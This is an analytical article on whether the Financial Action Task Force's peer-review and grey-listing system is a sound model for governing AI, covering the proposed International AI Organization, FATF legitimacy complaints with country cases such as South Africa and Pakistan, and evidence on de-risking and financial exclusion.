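# Criticisms of the Financial Action Task Force as a model for governing AI

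## How the FATF works and what AI proposals borrow from it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Governments in the system examine one another's laws and enforcement, and the FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious failings. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, but being listed can drive away banks and investors, which gives governments a reason to change their laws.

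Several proposals for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) copy parts of this design. The most detailed would certify countries as adequate regulators of AI and restrict trade with the rest. Critics of the FATF object that a small group of members makes rules for everyone else, that politics influences which countries are listed, and that the system causes excessive caution and paperwork. Another worry is that an AI version would entrench the lead of countries already ahead in AI. How far these criticisms apply to the AI proposals depends on which parts of the FATF's design they adopt.

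### A task force without a treaty

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at its Paris summit in 1989. The summit leaders drew its members from the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries, according to a history on the legal website LatestLaws. FATF President Marshall Billingslea recalled at a meeting of the organisation's ministers in Washington that it began with 16 members and a narrow focus on the profits of drug trafficking and organised crime (FATF, 2019). The FATF later added terrorist financing and weapons proliferation to its work.

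Governments meant the FATF to be temporary and kept renewing its term until April 2019, when ministers made it open-ended without writing a treaty. The FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) describes the members as governments and a few organisations that cooperate by simple agreement, as a "task force". Their assembly, the Plenary, normally meets in February, June and October and decides by consensus.

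Digital Watch's *Financial Action Task Force* puts the present membership at 38 countries plus the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Russia, one of those countries, has been suspended since February 2023, according to the FATF's list. Most other countries take part through nine regional bodies, such as the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group. These bodies are associate members of the FATF. They attend its meetings, commit to endorsing its standards and evaluate their own members by what the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* calls "the same or similar procedures". A country that joins neither the FATF nor a regional body becomes subject to review for that reason alone.

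### From evaluation to the grey list and off it

The FATF's standards are 40 Recommendations, which range from making money laundering a crime to checking the identity of bank customers. Every country in the network undergoes a mutual evaluation, a peer review by officials from other countries. The evaluation has two parts (FATF, 2022). For technical compliance, assessors check whether the necessary laws and institutions exist, and rate the country on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they assess whether the system works by rating 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering, as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with model legislation and no prosecutions can therefore do well on the first part and badly on the second.

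An FATF member's evaluation starts at least 18 months before the Plenary discusses the result. The country submits its laws and data, the assessors visit, and the two sides exchange drafts of the report. The country bears the burden of proof. The Plenary then discusses the report for three or four hours and adopts it as the FATF's own, together with a road map of the most urgent reforms.

Poor ratings send a country to a review group inside the FATF. The current round of evaluations, the fifth, began in 2024. In the October 2024 text of the FATF's procedures for that round, any one of these results is enough:

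- 15 or more Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant;
- three or more such ratings among six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorist assets, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions;
- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
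- low effectiveness on six or more of the 11 outcomes.

The FATF (2022) amended these procedures again in June 2026, and it still applies an older set to countries evaluated in the fourth round. Any delegation with "direct and specific knowledge" of serious problems can also nominate a country for review, regardless of the numerical criteria.

A second filter decides which of the referred countries come under active review. The review group gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money, a measure of the cash and deposits in an economy. The FATF (2024) revised this filter to relieve least developed countries, the United Nations' category for the poorest states, and expected that the reforms could halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next cycle. Its announcement and procedures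 do not quite match. According to the announcement, a least developed country stays out of active review unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk, but under the procedures, one with more than $10 billion of broad money stays out only if the review group reaches consensus that it poses no such risk.

The country then enters an observation period, which usually lasts 12 months, or normally two years for a least developed country. If it carries out most of its road map in that time, it leaves the process without being listed. Otherwise, the review group draws up a revised plan with deadlines, the government commits to it at a high political level, and the FATF adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", better known as the grey list.

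Iraq recently went through this first half. After its evaluation report in November 2024, it brought in controls to keep criminals out of important sectors and measures against money laundering through real estate, but it joined the grey list in June 2026 with a nine-point plan. The plan includes more prosecutions, better detection of informal money transfers and closer attention to who really owns companies. Kuwait joined the list in February 2026 with three items left to fix, although the FATF (2026) said it had made "significant progress on the vast majority" of its recommended actions.

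Côte d'Ivoire's case shows how a country leaves the FATF's increased monitoring list. It joined the list in October 2024 and committed to a plan that included a sustained rise in investigations and prosecutions. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete. This finding triggers a visit by a team of at least five people, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. Côte d'Ivoire came off the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

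Some countries stay on the grey list for longer than two years. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June, including Haiti, which had been on the list since June 2021 and had missed every deadline in its plan. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters, in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, that Vietnam stayed on the list in October with a warning over slow reform.

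The FATF puts a country on its second list, the black list, if the country refuses to commit to a plan or fails to make enough progress. It first calls on governments to have their banks apply extra checks to business with the country, and can then call for countermeasures. Three countries are on the black list. Iran and North Korea face countermeasures, and Myanmar faces the extra checks.

### A list without penalties

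The FATF says alongside the grey list that it does not ask for enhanced checks on the listed countries, and that its standards do not provide for cutting off whole classes of customers. It does encourage governments to consider the listing when they assess risk.

National regulators pass that encouragement on to the firms they supervise. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) urged licensed firms to consider grey listings when they assess clients and transactions, while acknowledging that the FATF had not asked for enhanced checks. The US Treasury's notice likewise told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies.

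A cautious bank responds to such advice by asking for more paperwork, charging higher fees or refusing the business, because its supervisor will want an explanation if it ignores the listing and turns out to have handled dirty money. Refusals matter most in correspondent banking, in which a bank in one country makes and receives payments for a bank in another. People in a country whose banks lose these partners have trouble paying for imports or receiving money from relatives abroad, which gives them a reason to press their own government for reform. This pressure from banks and investors, in place of formal sanctions, is called market enforcement.

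An encyclopaedia text hosted by the Swiss university EPFL describes this sequence for the black list. Banks shifted business away from listed countries, and companies and politicians there pushed for laws that met the FATF's standards. This is weaker evidence for the grey list, because the FATF asks for much less there and the effect of the listing is hard to separate from that of the weaknesses that led to it. The grey list does show that thousands of private firms, each looking after its own risk, set the size of the penalty, rather than anyone at the FATF.

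### The International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) adapted this system to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), which has not been created, to oversee how countries regulate civilian but not military AI. Its main focus would be "frontier" models capable enough to threaten public safety.

Under the plan, countries with advanced AI industries first set up their own regulators, share what they learn and help other countries build similar agencies. A group of like-minded states then founds the IAIO, which works with national regulators on minimum standards. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would have to run three kinds of licence. The first covers developing and releasing models that take more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic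 operations, a threshold that would be adjusted as algorithms improve. The second covers the firms that train these models. The third covers large data centres, for instance those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms and would have to account for the chips they buy.

The IAIO would then certify countries based on whether they have written the standards into law and whether they can reliably enforce them. The second test follows the FATF's assessment of its 11 outcomes. Leaving companies to national regulators is practically attractive to a frontier state, a country that is home to developers of the most capable models, because it would not have to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. A country with few regulators of its own could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf.

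Trager and colleagues propose making trade depend on certification, which they call conditional market access. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI models, finished products and inputs such as specialised chips to those countries. The import ban would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can't stop a model used in an online service at the border as they can a shipment of chips. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export control methods would have to develop further to cope with software.

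An optional last step makes enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Sanctions usually suffer from free riding, since each state would like others to bear the burden of punishing an offender. Under this rule, a state that declines to enforce the restrictions risks losing its own certificate, so enforcement becomes the default and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues point to some areas of maritime regulation where such a requirement has worked. They also warn that the stricter agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one very large market left, others could follow or the whole arrangement could revert to its weaker form. The FATF has a somewhat similar rule, since one of its Recommendations covers how countries must treat higher-risk jurisdictions, and assessors rate each country on it.

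### Looser borrowings

Two other proposals mention the FATF more briefly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A footnote lists the FATF as a comparison, beside the UN's aviation agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper leaves open how to induce countries to take part. Its support for the model is not fully independent, because Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie co-wrote both papers.

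The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, borrows the FATF's reliance on markets for enforcement, which the IAIO would largely replace with trade law. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* proposes a body under the G20, the forum of major economies, with no treaty and no binding rules. Members would review one another's regulators, as in the FATF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. If a member fell short, companies would withdraw and investment would slow. SCSP cites as precedent the effect of grey-listing on foreign investment in Pakistan.

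### How close the copies are

Trager and colleagues took as much from aviation and shipping as from finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee air safety. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls below the UN agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. The International Maritime Organization audits states similarly, and foreign ports may hold or turn away ships from a country that fails.

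| System | What a failing country faces | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| FATF grey list | Public naming and the reaction to it | Banks and investors |
| FATF black list | Extra checks or countermeasures | Governments, at the FATF's call |
| Civil aviation | A bar on its airlines | National aviation regulators |
| Shipping | Detention of its ships or refusal of entry | Port authorities |
| IAIO (proposed) | Bans on its AI products and on chip sales to it | Certified states, through trade law |
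| FAIRR (proposed) | Business withdrawals and less investment | Companies and investors |

The IAIO's penalties are more like those of the aviation system than the FATF's grey list. Their nearest match within the FATF is the black list, but the FATF applies that to only three countries, while the IAIO would use its trade bans against every country without a certificate.

The two systems also differ in how they treat countries that have not been evaluated. Trager and colleagues treat the FATF's lists as its version of certification, but the lists name only countries that fail. A country that nobody has evaluated yet is on neither list, so its banks can operate as before. Under the IAIO, such a country would have no certificate, and the trade restrictions would apply to it until it earned one.

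## Who makes the rules and who gets listed

Critics who call the FATF illegitimate may be making any of three complaints. One is about consent, since most countries have to follow standards they had no vote on. Another is about procedure, since the FATF decides in closed meetings and hears no appeals. The third is that it is biased, listing some countries and sparing others whose failings are just as bad. An institution can have one of these faults without the others. A closed committee can reach fair decisions, for example, and even if every country had a vote, the majority could still treat one of them unfairly.

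### Rules without a vote

The argument from consent runs roughly like this:

1. The FATF's standards reach more than 200 jurisdictions, and a country that ignores them risks a listing.
2. Countries that have to live under a set of rules should have a vote on them.
3. Only the FATF's 40 members have a vote.
4. So most countries live under rules to which they have not consented.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. Maslen (2023), in *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, writes that the consensus rule gives every member a de facto veto. The regional bodies can join the Plenary's working groups but do not share in its decisions. South Africa is the only African member. The FATF states in its principles that it depends on input from the regional bodies "as much as from its own members", but Maslen found little public information on how this works in practice. Moraes, a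 scholar Maslen cites, judged that these bodies spend a disproportionate share of their effort checking compliance, at the expense of shaping the standards.

Until the late 1990s the FATF aimed its policies only at its own members, and most of the regional bodies date from 1997 to 2004. Much of the world therefore joined a system whose basic rules already existed. The FATF has since revised those rules several times, with public consultations, so countries that joined later have had some say in the current version.

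Otudor and Bagheri (2023), in *Legitimacy of power exercised by FATF under international law*, argue for opening up FATF's membership. They say the present arrangement "appears discriminatory" and could weaken compliance, because countries feel more committed to the rules of a body they belong to. The compliance claim is a prediction, and South Africa is some evidence against it because it was grey-listed despite being a full member, but one country can't settle the question.

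The usual objection to open membership is that it would weaken the standards. Maslen attributes this view to Stephenson, who thinks the content of the rules matters more than equal representation. Because decisions are made by consensus, 200 members would mean 200 vetoes, some held by governments whose banks profit from lax rules. Universal membership would therefore need a different way of deciding. In 2021 FACTI, a panel convened at the United Nations, proposed constituencies, in which one seat usually represents a group of countries. This would give every country a share of a vote but not a veto, which seems a better answer to the objection than simply admitting everyone.

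So far the FATF has given non-members more say in its discussions but no vote. Its Guest Initiative lets individual countries from the regional bodies attend the Plenary and working groups in their own right. Jamaica and Nigeria joined Kenya as guests in October 2025 (FATF 2025). Kenya was on the grey list at the time, and Nigeria came off it at the first meeting it attended as a guest. In June 2026 the FATF launched a Global Strategy Group, in which the chairs of the regional bodies advise the FATF president (FATF 2026).

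Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico was president of the FATF until the end of June 2026, and Vivek Aggarwal of India became vice-president in July. These appointments make the FATF look less like a G7 club, but they do nothing for non-members, since Mexico and India already belong to it. The presidency has now passed to Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom, a G7 country.

### Closed meetings and no appeal

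A listing can seriously harm a country's economy. A body with that power ought to give reasons for its decisions and let the affected country appeal to someone who did not make them. Critics say that the FATF explains its decisions only in part and offers no independent appeal.

The FATF publishes its criteria, its evaluation reports and the action plans of listed countries. It does not typically publish detailed accounts of its Plenary discussions, and Maslen found very little public information about the review group that prepares the listings. Van Duyne and colleagues, whom Maslen cites, point out that there is no formal way to dispute a final decision. David Lewis, formerly the FATF's top official, complained after leaving that it picked its presidents informally. He also described constant pressure from governments to fill posts in the secretariat with their own staff instead of the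 winners of an open competition.

Countries under review get a hearing. According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA 2025), they meet one of the review group's regional "joint groups" three times a year to present their progress and ask for advice. The joint group also consults them on the draft action plan. This is useful, but the joint groups are part of the same system that recommends the listing.

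A roundtable at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, discussed these problems in November 2023. RUSI's *The Future of the Financial Action Task Force* describes a discussion of the FATF's "legitimacy deficit" and mentions public concern that its decisions had become increasingly politicised. The experts favoured small, regular reforms, including more transparency. They started from the principle that the FATF is ultimately "a force for good", so their preference for modest change is not much of an argument against people who reject that principle. An earlier RUSI commentary by Chase, Keatinge and Reimer proposed an ombuds office to investigate countries' grievances.

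There is a decent case that the FATF is the "least bad option", a question raised in the roundtable's subtitle. Without it, large markets would still keep their own lists. Vanuatu rewrote its laws to satisfy the FATF and came off the grey list, yet remained on the European Commission's list. Maslen notes that countries in this position get little guidance on how to leave such lists. A common process with published criteria is better than several private ones. That is a reason to keep the FATF, but it doesn't justify the lack of an appeal process, which an ombuds office could provide at small cost.

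### Who has been on the list

The charge of partiality needs more evidence than the other two, because it depends on a comparison:

1. The FATF should treat countries with similar failings alike.
2. Some rich countries have failings at least as serious as those of listed countries.
3. The FATF does not list these rich countries.
4. Their influence over the FATF is the best explanation.

Gallant (2024), in *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide*, notes that the United States and Switzerland came top of the 2022 Financial Secrecy Index, which ranks countries by how much financial secrecy they supply to the rest of the world. Gallant also names Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan as leading suppliers, and says that the FATF has listed none of them. All six are FATF members. A series of studies from 2017 to 2022 found rampant money laundering in British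 Columbia, but they did not lead the FATF to consider listing Canada either.

The lists lean heavily towards poorer countries. From 2010 to 2020 the FATF listed 65 jurisdictions, none of them in the G7. After the February 2024 Plenary, 12 of the 21 countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to De Koker's *FATF greylisting* (2024). The region had six of the 22 countries on the FATF's June 2026 list. After October's removals it had four of 18 (Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan), based on a notice carried by Newsroom America that mentions no additions.

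Gallant goes too far in saying that no developed country was on the 2023 lists. The FATF listed Bulgaria, a member of the European Union, in October of that year, and the FATF's *grey list* (2026) shows that Monaco followed in June 2024 and Kuwait in February 2026. Wealth alone therefore does not keep a country off, but none of the three is an FATF member in its own right, so their listings fit the theory that influence protects countries about as well as any other.

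The pattern could reflect bias, weaker institutions in poorer countries, or FATF criteria that reward wealth. De Koker's evidence favours the last two. De Koker notes that effectiveness is often closely associated with a country's wealth, and that low effectiveness ratings are enough to start the process that leads to a listing. Good ratings require trained investigators, functioning courts and reliable company registers, which cost money. The ratings do not measure how much dirty money passes through a country, and De Koker observes that the listed countries are generally not the ones that hold the greatest share of the world's criminal proceeds. Unbiased assessors could therefore produce the list that Gallant complains about. The fault would then lie in what the FATF measures, and since its members chose the measures, the complaint would again be about consent.

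Gallant's comparisons don't rule this out. The secrecy index counts the volume of financial business as well as secrecy, so a huge financial centre can rank above a small one with worse laws. To prove favouritism, one would need to find a country whose FATF ratings met the threshold for review but which escaped listing without making the required reforms. Canada may be a fair test, because the FATF adopted a new evaluation of it in June 2026, under thresholds that apply to every country.

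The sharp fall in sub-Saharan Africa's share of the list is also hard to reconcile with a fixed prejudice against the region. Seven of its countries have left the list since October 2025 by completing their plans, and none of the four countries that joined in 2026 is African. These changes don't show whether a large rich country with the same failings would have had to do the same work.

The FATF conceded part of the argument about wealth in its 2024 reforms for least developed countries, which include a longer observation period. De Koker had proposed an extra six or 12 months, or ideally a period tailored to each country. The FATF's extension doesn't cover middle-income countries such as Kenya and South Africa. It also doesn't explain the recent removals from the list, which happened because countries finished the plans they already had.

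### South Africa, 2021 to 2025

South Africa's listing illustrates these complaints. The FATF adopted its evaluation of the country in June 2021, and by De Koker's count the report required 67 actions. The government drew up new policies on its main risks and amended its laws on terrorist financing and the related sanctions. In a February 2023 statement, the FATF acknowledged "significant progress" but put South Africa on the grey list, with eight strategic deficiencies still to fix.

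The drop from 67 to eight overstates the country's progress, because the first figure counts separate actions and the second counts strategic deficiencies, each of which can cover several actions. But the country had clearly improved, and it kept improving. In October 2023 the FATF re-rated 18 of the country's 20 deficiencies in recognition of its reforms.

The European Union and the United Kingdom had their own lists of high-risk countries, and their banks had to make extra checks on those countries. The European Commission added South Africa in May 2023, and the UK did so that December, two months after the FATF had raised South Africa's ratings. De Koker uses this timeline to dispute the claim that such lists protect other countries from risk. If the lists were meant to protect, the EU and the UK should have added South Africa in June 2021, when the evaluation came out and the weaknesses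 were at their worst. Listing a country after it has done much of the work to fix them looks more like punishment for being slow.

This is De Koker's best argument, and the UK has since moved in the same direction. Since 30 June 2026, British rules have automatically required extra checks only for countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Firms must still make these checks where they find a high risk for other reasons, which can include geography.

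Defenders of the grey list can respond that it works as a threat. South Africa made most of its early reforms while it could still avoid being listed, and the threat would stop working if the FATF never carried it out. De Koker replies that the black list would still be there for countries that refuse to improve, and that banks read the evaluation reports anyway. South Africa's experience can't show which side is right, because the government faced all of these pressures at once.

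Countries can get off the list sooner than De Koker estimated. Many action plans call for a "sustained" increase in, for example, prosecutions, and De Koker reckoned that proving this keeps a country on the list for at least three years. South Africa came off in October 2025, after two years and eight months. Côte d'Ivoire took two years and Monaco two years and four months, and both had to show a sustained increase of some kind.

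The long list of required actions and the reforms that followed suggest that South Africa's failings were real, although Gallant suspects that the listing owed more to the FATF's distorted view. South Africa was also a FATF member, with a vote on the standards it failed to meet. It remains unclear whether other countries would have been treated the same way.

### The charge of politics

Politics certainly affects who belongs to the FATF, but it is harder to tell whether it also decides which countries are listed. According to the statement reposted by Politicsweb, the Plenary that listed South Africa also suspended Russia's membership, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Yet Russia is on neither the grey list nor the black list.

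The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left the FATF's grey list in February 2024. Two months later, the European Parliament voted to keep it on the EU's own list. De Koker finds it unclear why the EU's members went along with the FATF's decision if they doubted that the UAE deserved it. The European Commission and many EU governments sit in the FATF, but the Parliament does not, so those who agreed to the delisting may never have shared the Parliament's doubts. The split shows that a delisting can be contestable, but calling this one a political favour goes beyond the evidence, because the FATF and the Parliament may have applied different tests.

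Pakistan is a more troubling case. It joined the grey list in June 2018, after the United States and European allies nominated it and more than a year before its next mutual evaluation report appeared. Governments have more discretion when they nominate a country than when a listing follows from its ratings. Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items on its plan by June 2021 but stayed on the list. The following month, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of India's ruling party that India had helped keep Pakistan there, and Pakistan's government cited the remark as proof that the process was political. Pakistan came off the list in October 2022, having completed 34 items across two plans.

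A politician's boast to supporters does not prove that India decided anything, and the length of the plans suggests that Pakistan had real gaps to close. But the charge could still be true, because when removal from a list depends on consensus, a single hostile member can delay it. The meetings are closed, so outsiders have no good way to find out whether one did.

### The IAIO's founders and its board

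Trager and colleagues allow for the IAIO to start as the FATF did, with a few states agreeing on the first standards before most countries had joined. Latecomers would then have less time to adjust than countries outside the FATF had in the 1990s, because they would face trade restrictions from the start.

The proposal handles representation better than the FATF in some ways. Trager and colleagues would reserve influence for frontier states but also give seats to others. If those seats carry votes, countries without leading AI developers would have a formal power that the FATF's regional bodies lack. If the reserved influence were a veto, a frontier state could block any standard that its own companies disliked, whereas extra votes would only help it outvote smaller countries. Some such privilege may be needed in practice, because a frontier state that expected to lose every vote might stay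 out, and the IAIO would then fail to cover the models it exists to regulate.

Trager and colleagues themselves warn that states could misuse the system for political ends. The FATF's history suggests this could happen through nominations that bypass the criteria, decisions to restore a country's good standing, and staff appointments. A new organisation could publish its reasons for each refusal and set up an independent appeals process from the start, which is easier than adding one once governments are used to working without it.

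Neutral criteria would be harder to find, because a country's ability to enforce its AI rules depends on money, much as the FATF's effectiveness ratings do. The offer to monitor companies for countries with few regulators would help if accepting it counted in full towards a certificate.

The optional IAIO rule that requires enforcement for certification would make every disputed case more consequential. The UK could drop its automatic checks on grey-listed countries because the FATF does not ask for such checks. Under the optional IAIO rule, a government would be under pressure to restrict trade with a country even if it thought that country had lost its certificate for political reasons.

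## Over-compliance, financial exclusion and box-ticking

Rules against money laundering can go wrong in two opposite ways. Over-compliance means applying a rule more strictly or widely than it requires, as when a bank turns away every customer from a grey-listed country. Box-ticking compliance means adopting the laws and procedures that assessors look for without achieving their purpose. A country can have both problems at once, with poor people unable to open bank accounts while courts convict hardly any money launderers.

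The remedies for over-compliance and box-ticking conflict. If a listing did less damage, banks would have less reason to overreact, but governments would also have less reason to do more than pass a few laws.

### Why banks do more than the FATF asks

A bank risks a large fine if it handles dirty money, but loses only a customer's business if it turns an honest one away. Suppose a large bank earns $300,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a small bank abroad, and estimates a 0.2% chance each year of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000 a year, so the account is worth keeping.

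Then the FATF grey-lists the small bank's country. The large bank now has to spend $100,000 a year on extra checks, and it raises its estimate of the risk to 0.5%, which makes the expected fine $250,000. It would lose $50,000 a year on average, so it closes the account. It doesn't count the harm to the small bank's customers. Closing the accounts of every bank in the country without assessing each one's risk is called de-risking.

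Regulators can be just as cautious. Pisa (2019), in *Does the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Help or Hinder Financial Inclusion?*, reports the complaint that supervisors in some developing countries write stricter rules than the FATF requires because they are afraid of breaching its standards. The FATF allows simpler identity checks for low-risk customers, but De Koker pointed out in 2012 that banks did not have to use them. A bank could therefore put every customer through the full checks, even if many poor people could not pass them.

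*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes what happens inside a bank after the FATF lists a country. Many banks keep country risk ratings in automated systems, which they typically update only when the FATF publishes its list. Payments that used to go through automatically may then wait for manual review, which adds cost and delay. The bank may also lower its limits for the country or end its correspondent relationship with a local bank, whose customers are left without service if the local bank can't find a replacement.

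The FATF's published statements about a country can also be out of date. In June 2026, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas warned firms that the FATF had deferred its reporting on Haiti and Syria, so its older statements still applied but might not reflect either country's current controls. An automated rating based only on the country's name would omit that caveat.

### How much money stops coming in

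Researchers have disagreed about whether grey-listing has an economic effect. Kudrle (2009) and Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on cross-border banking, while Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) and Morse (2019) found clear falls. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, reviewed these studies and then produced the largest estimate relative to GDP, much larger than Lagarda and Verastegui's.

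| Study | Data | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, yearly, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on total bank claims |
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payment counts, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments into listed countries |
| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down by about 15–16% |
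| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, quarterly, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, quarterly, mostly 2005–2022 | Banking and capital inflows down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The studies that found no consistent effect had less suitable data. Kudrle looked only at tax havens, and Balakina and colleagues used yearly figures, in which a drop that lasts a few months may not show up. Collin and colleagues had monthly counts of payments sent through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. They found no consistent change in payments leaving listed countries, and no fall in payments between two listed countries. This suggests the caution comes from banks in unlisted countries, although one might expect those banks to slow payments in both directions.

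One of Lagarda and Verastegui's two main methods compares a country's inflows in the quarters around its listing with what its own history and world conditions would predict. An algorithm chooses the control variables from a long list of economic variables, such as credit ratings and interest rates. This method produced the range of 1.3–2.6%, although the paper's conclusion gives a wider range, starting at 0.7%.

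The other method looks for a sudden break in the quarter when the FATF publishes the listing. Banking inflows dropped by about 1.25% of quarterly GDP at that point, and capital inflows by 1.43%. To check that the timing was not a coincidence, Lagarda and Verastegui reassigned the listings to the dates of other FATF statements 500 times. The effects at these false dates were close to zero.

The sudden break is the best evidence that banks and investors react to the listing itself. A country's controls do not suddenly get worse in the quarter when the FATF publishes its decision, and the evaluation report has usually been public for some time. Emerging and developing countries suffered most. By one of the paper's estimates, their banking inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP, compared with 0.9% in advanced economies.

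For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, a fall in capital inflows of 1.3–2.6% of GDP would be a loss of $325–650 million per quarter around the time of the listing. Kida and Paetzold's estimate would make it $1.9 billion. Their sample contains more developing countries, but this cannot explain most of the gap, because Lagarda and Verastegui put the fall at only about 2.5% even in developing countries. The smaller estimate seems safer because two different methods support it, but it is still sensitive to the choice of controls. In Lagarda and Verastegui's simplest model, the fall in banking inflows was not statistically significant.

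Leaving the list restores only 40–70% of the capital inflows a country lost when it was listed. The invented country's inflows would fall by about $358 million a quarter when it was listed and rise by about $215 million a quarter when it was removed. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because a bank can close a correspondent account faster than it can build a new relationship. Their method covers only the year or so after removal, so inflows may recover further later.

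None of these figures directly measures over-compliance. Some of the missing money may have been criminal, in which case the banks were right to stop it. Lagarda and Verastegui cannot tell legal from illegal flows, though they argue that a drop this large must include a good deal of lawful business. Some money may also have moved to informal channels. Kida and Paetzold looked for this in the part of the balance of payments that statisticians cannot account for and found an increase too small to explain the fall.

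### Nigeria and the missing data on exclusion

Large totals are little help in working out who loses access to banking. The fullest attempt to find out is RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, a 2026 paper by Arzu Abbasova with Nigeria as its main case. The FATF put Nigeria on its grey list in February 2023, the country's third listing since 2001, and removed it in October 2025. Abbasova also interviewed people from other previously listed countries, including Ghana, Pakistan and the Philippines.

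Abbasova argues that the greatest harm comes indirectly, from the rush to get off the list. Governments and banks under pressure to finish an action plan adopt very cautious practices. These raise costs and lead banks to stop serving less profitable customers, and people without papers or a steady income are the easiest to drop.

In 2023, for example, Nigeria's central bank required holders of the most basic bank accounts to verify official identity numbers. The *NIN/BVN Bank Account Cut-Off Impact Snapshot* (2023), by the advocacy group Inclusion for all, warned that small traders who failed the check would be unable to make transactions. The group's *Formal exclusion threat to the most vulnerable Nigerians* reported that 29% of Nigerian adults had no national identity number and 51% had no bank verification number. More than half of the people without these numbers were poor, and most of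 those poor people lived in the north.

The timing fits Abbasova's argument but does not prove that the grey-listing caused the rule. *Inclusion for all* presents the rule as part of the central bank's effort to strengthen identity checks and keep the financial system stable, which the bank might have done anyway.

Nigerian banks also have a gentler way to manage the same risk. They limit transfers and balances on some accounts they open with few identity checks, the Nigerian organisation Spaces for Change told the FATF. This lets a market trader hold an account that would be of little use to a money launderer. Abbasova recommends similar flexibility for new rules, with a transition period for people who do not yet have identity documents.

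RUSI found no consistent quantitative evidence of how grey-listing affects access to finance at the country level. Abbasova wants governments to compare access before and after a listing. This would help, but account ownership has been rising almost everywhere, including by about 6% in low- and middle-income countries between 2021 and 2024. Ownership could therefore rise in a listed country even if the listing slowed its growth. A fair test would also need to compare listed countries with similar ones that the FATF did not list.

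### Are the assessors to blame?

FATF assessors mostly supported simpler checks for low-risk customers in their reports on 33 developing countries evaluated between 2015 and 2018, and in several reports they urged governments to introduce these checks or use them more widely. Pisa reviewed the reports and interviewed more than 20 experts and officials to test whether assessors punished countries for letting banks use simpler checks, which would make over-compliance a sensible response to the evaluations.

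This is good evidence that the FATF does not demand exclusion, but weaker evidence that exclusion is rare. Only two of the 33 reports raised concerns about over-compliance by financial institutions, leaving aside their treatment of non-profit organisations, yet more than ten found that a country's policies had hindered legitimate non-profits. Pisa suggests this is probably because the FATF requires assessors to consider how rules on terrorist financing affect non-profits. Assessors might well find more over-compliance by banks if the FATF told them to look for that too.

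The FATF has accepted that its standards can cause such harm. In 2021 it began a review of their unintended consequences, including de-risking and financial exclusion. It then amended Recommendation 1, which tells countries to base their controls on risk, and issued new guidance on financial inclusion in 2025. According to RUSI, the FATF now encourages countries to apply its rules proportionately.

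In June 2026 the FATF also changed Recommendation 6, on terrorist sanctions, so that asset freezes do not block humanitarian aid or the supplies people need to live. At the same meeting it gave observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies.

These reforms allow banks and regulators to be less strict, but they do little to change the incentives in the earlier example. A bank that closes an account still avoids the risk of a fine and pays nothing for the harm. The humanitarian exemption is narrower still, because it covers sanctions and not ordinary customers in grey-listed countries. Requiring assessors to look for over-compliance in every evaluation would go further, because it would give governments a reason to question banks that refuse too many people.

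### Reforms made for the assessors

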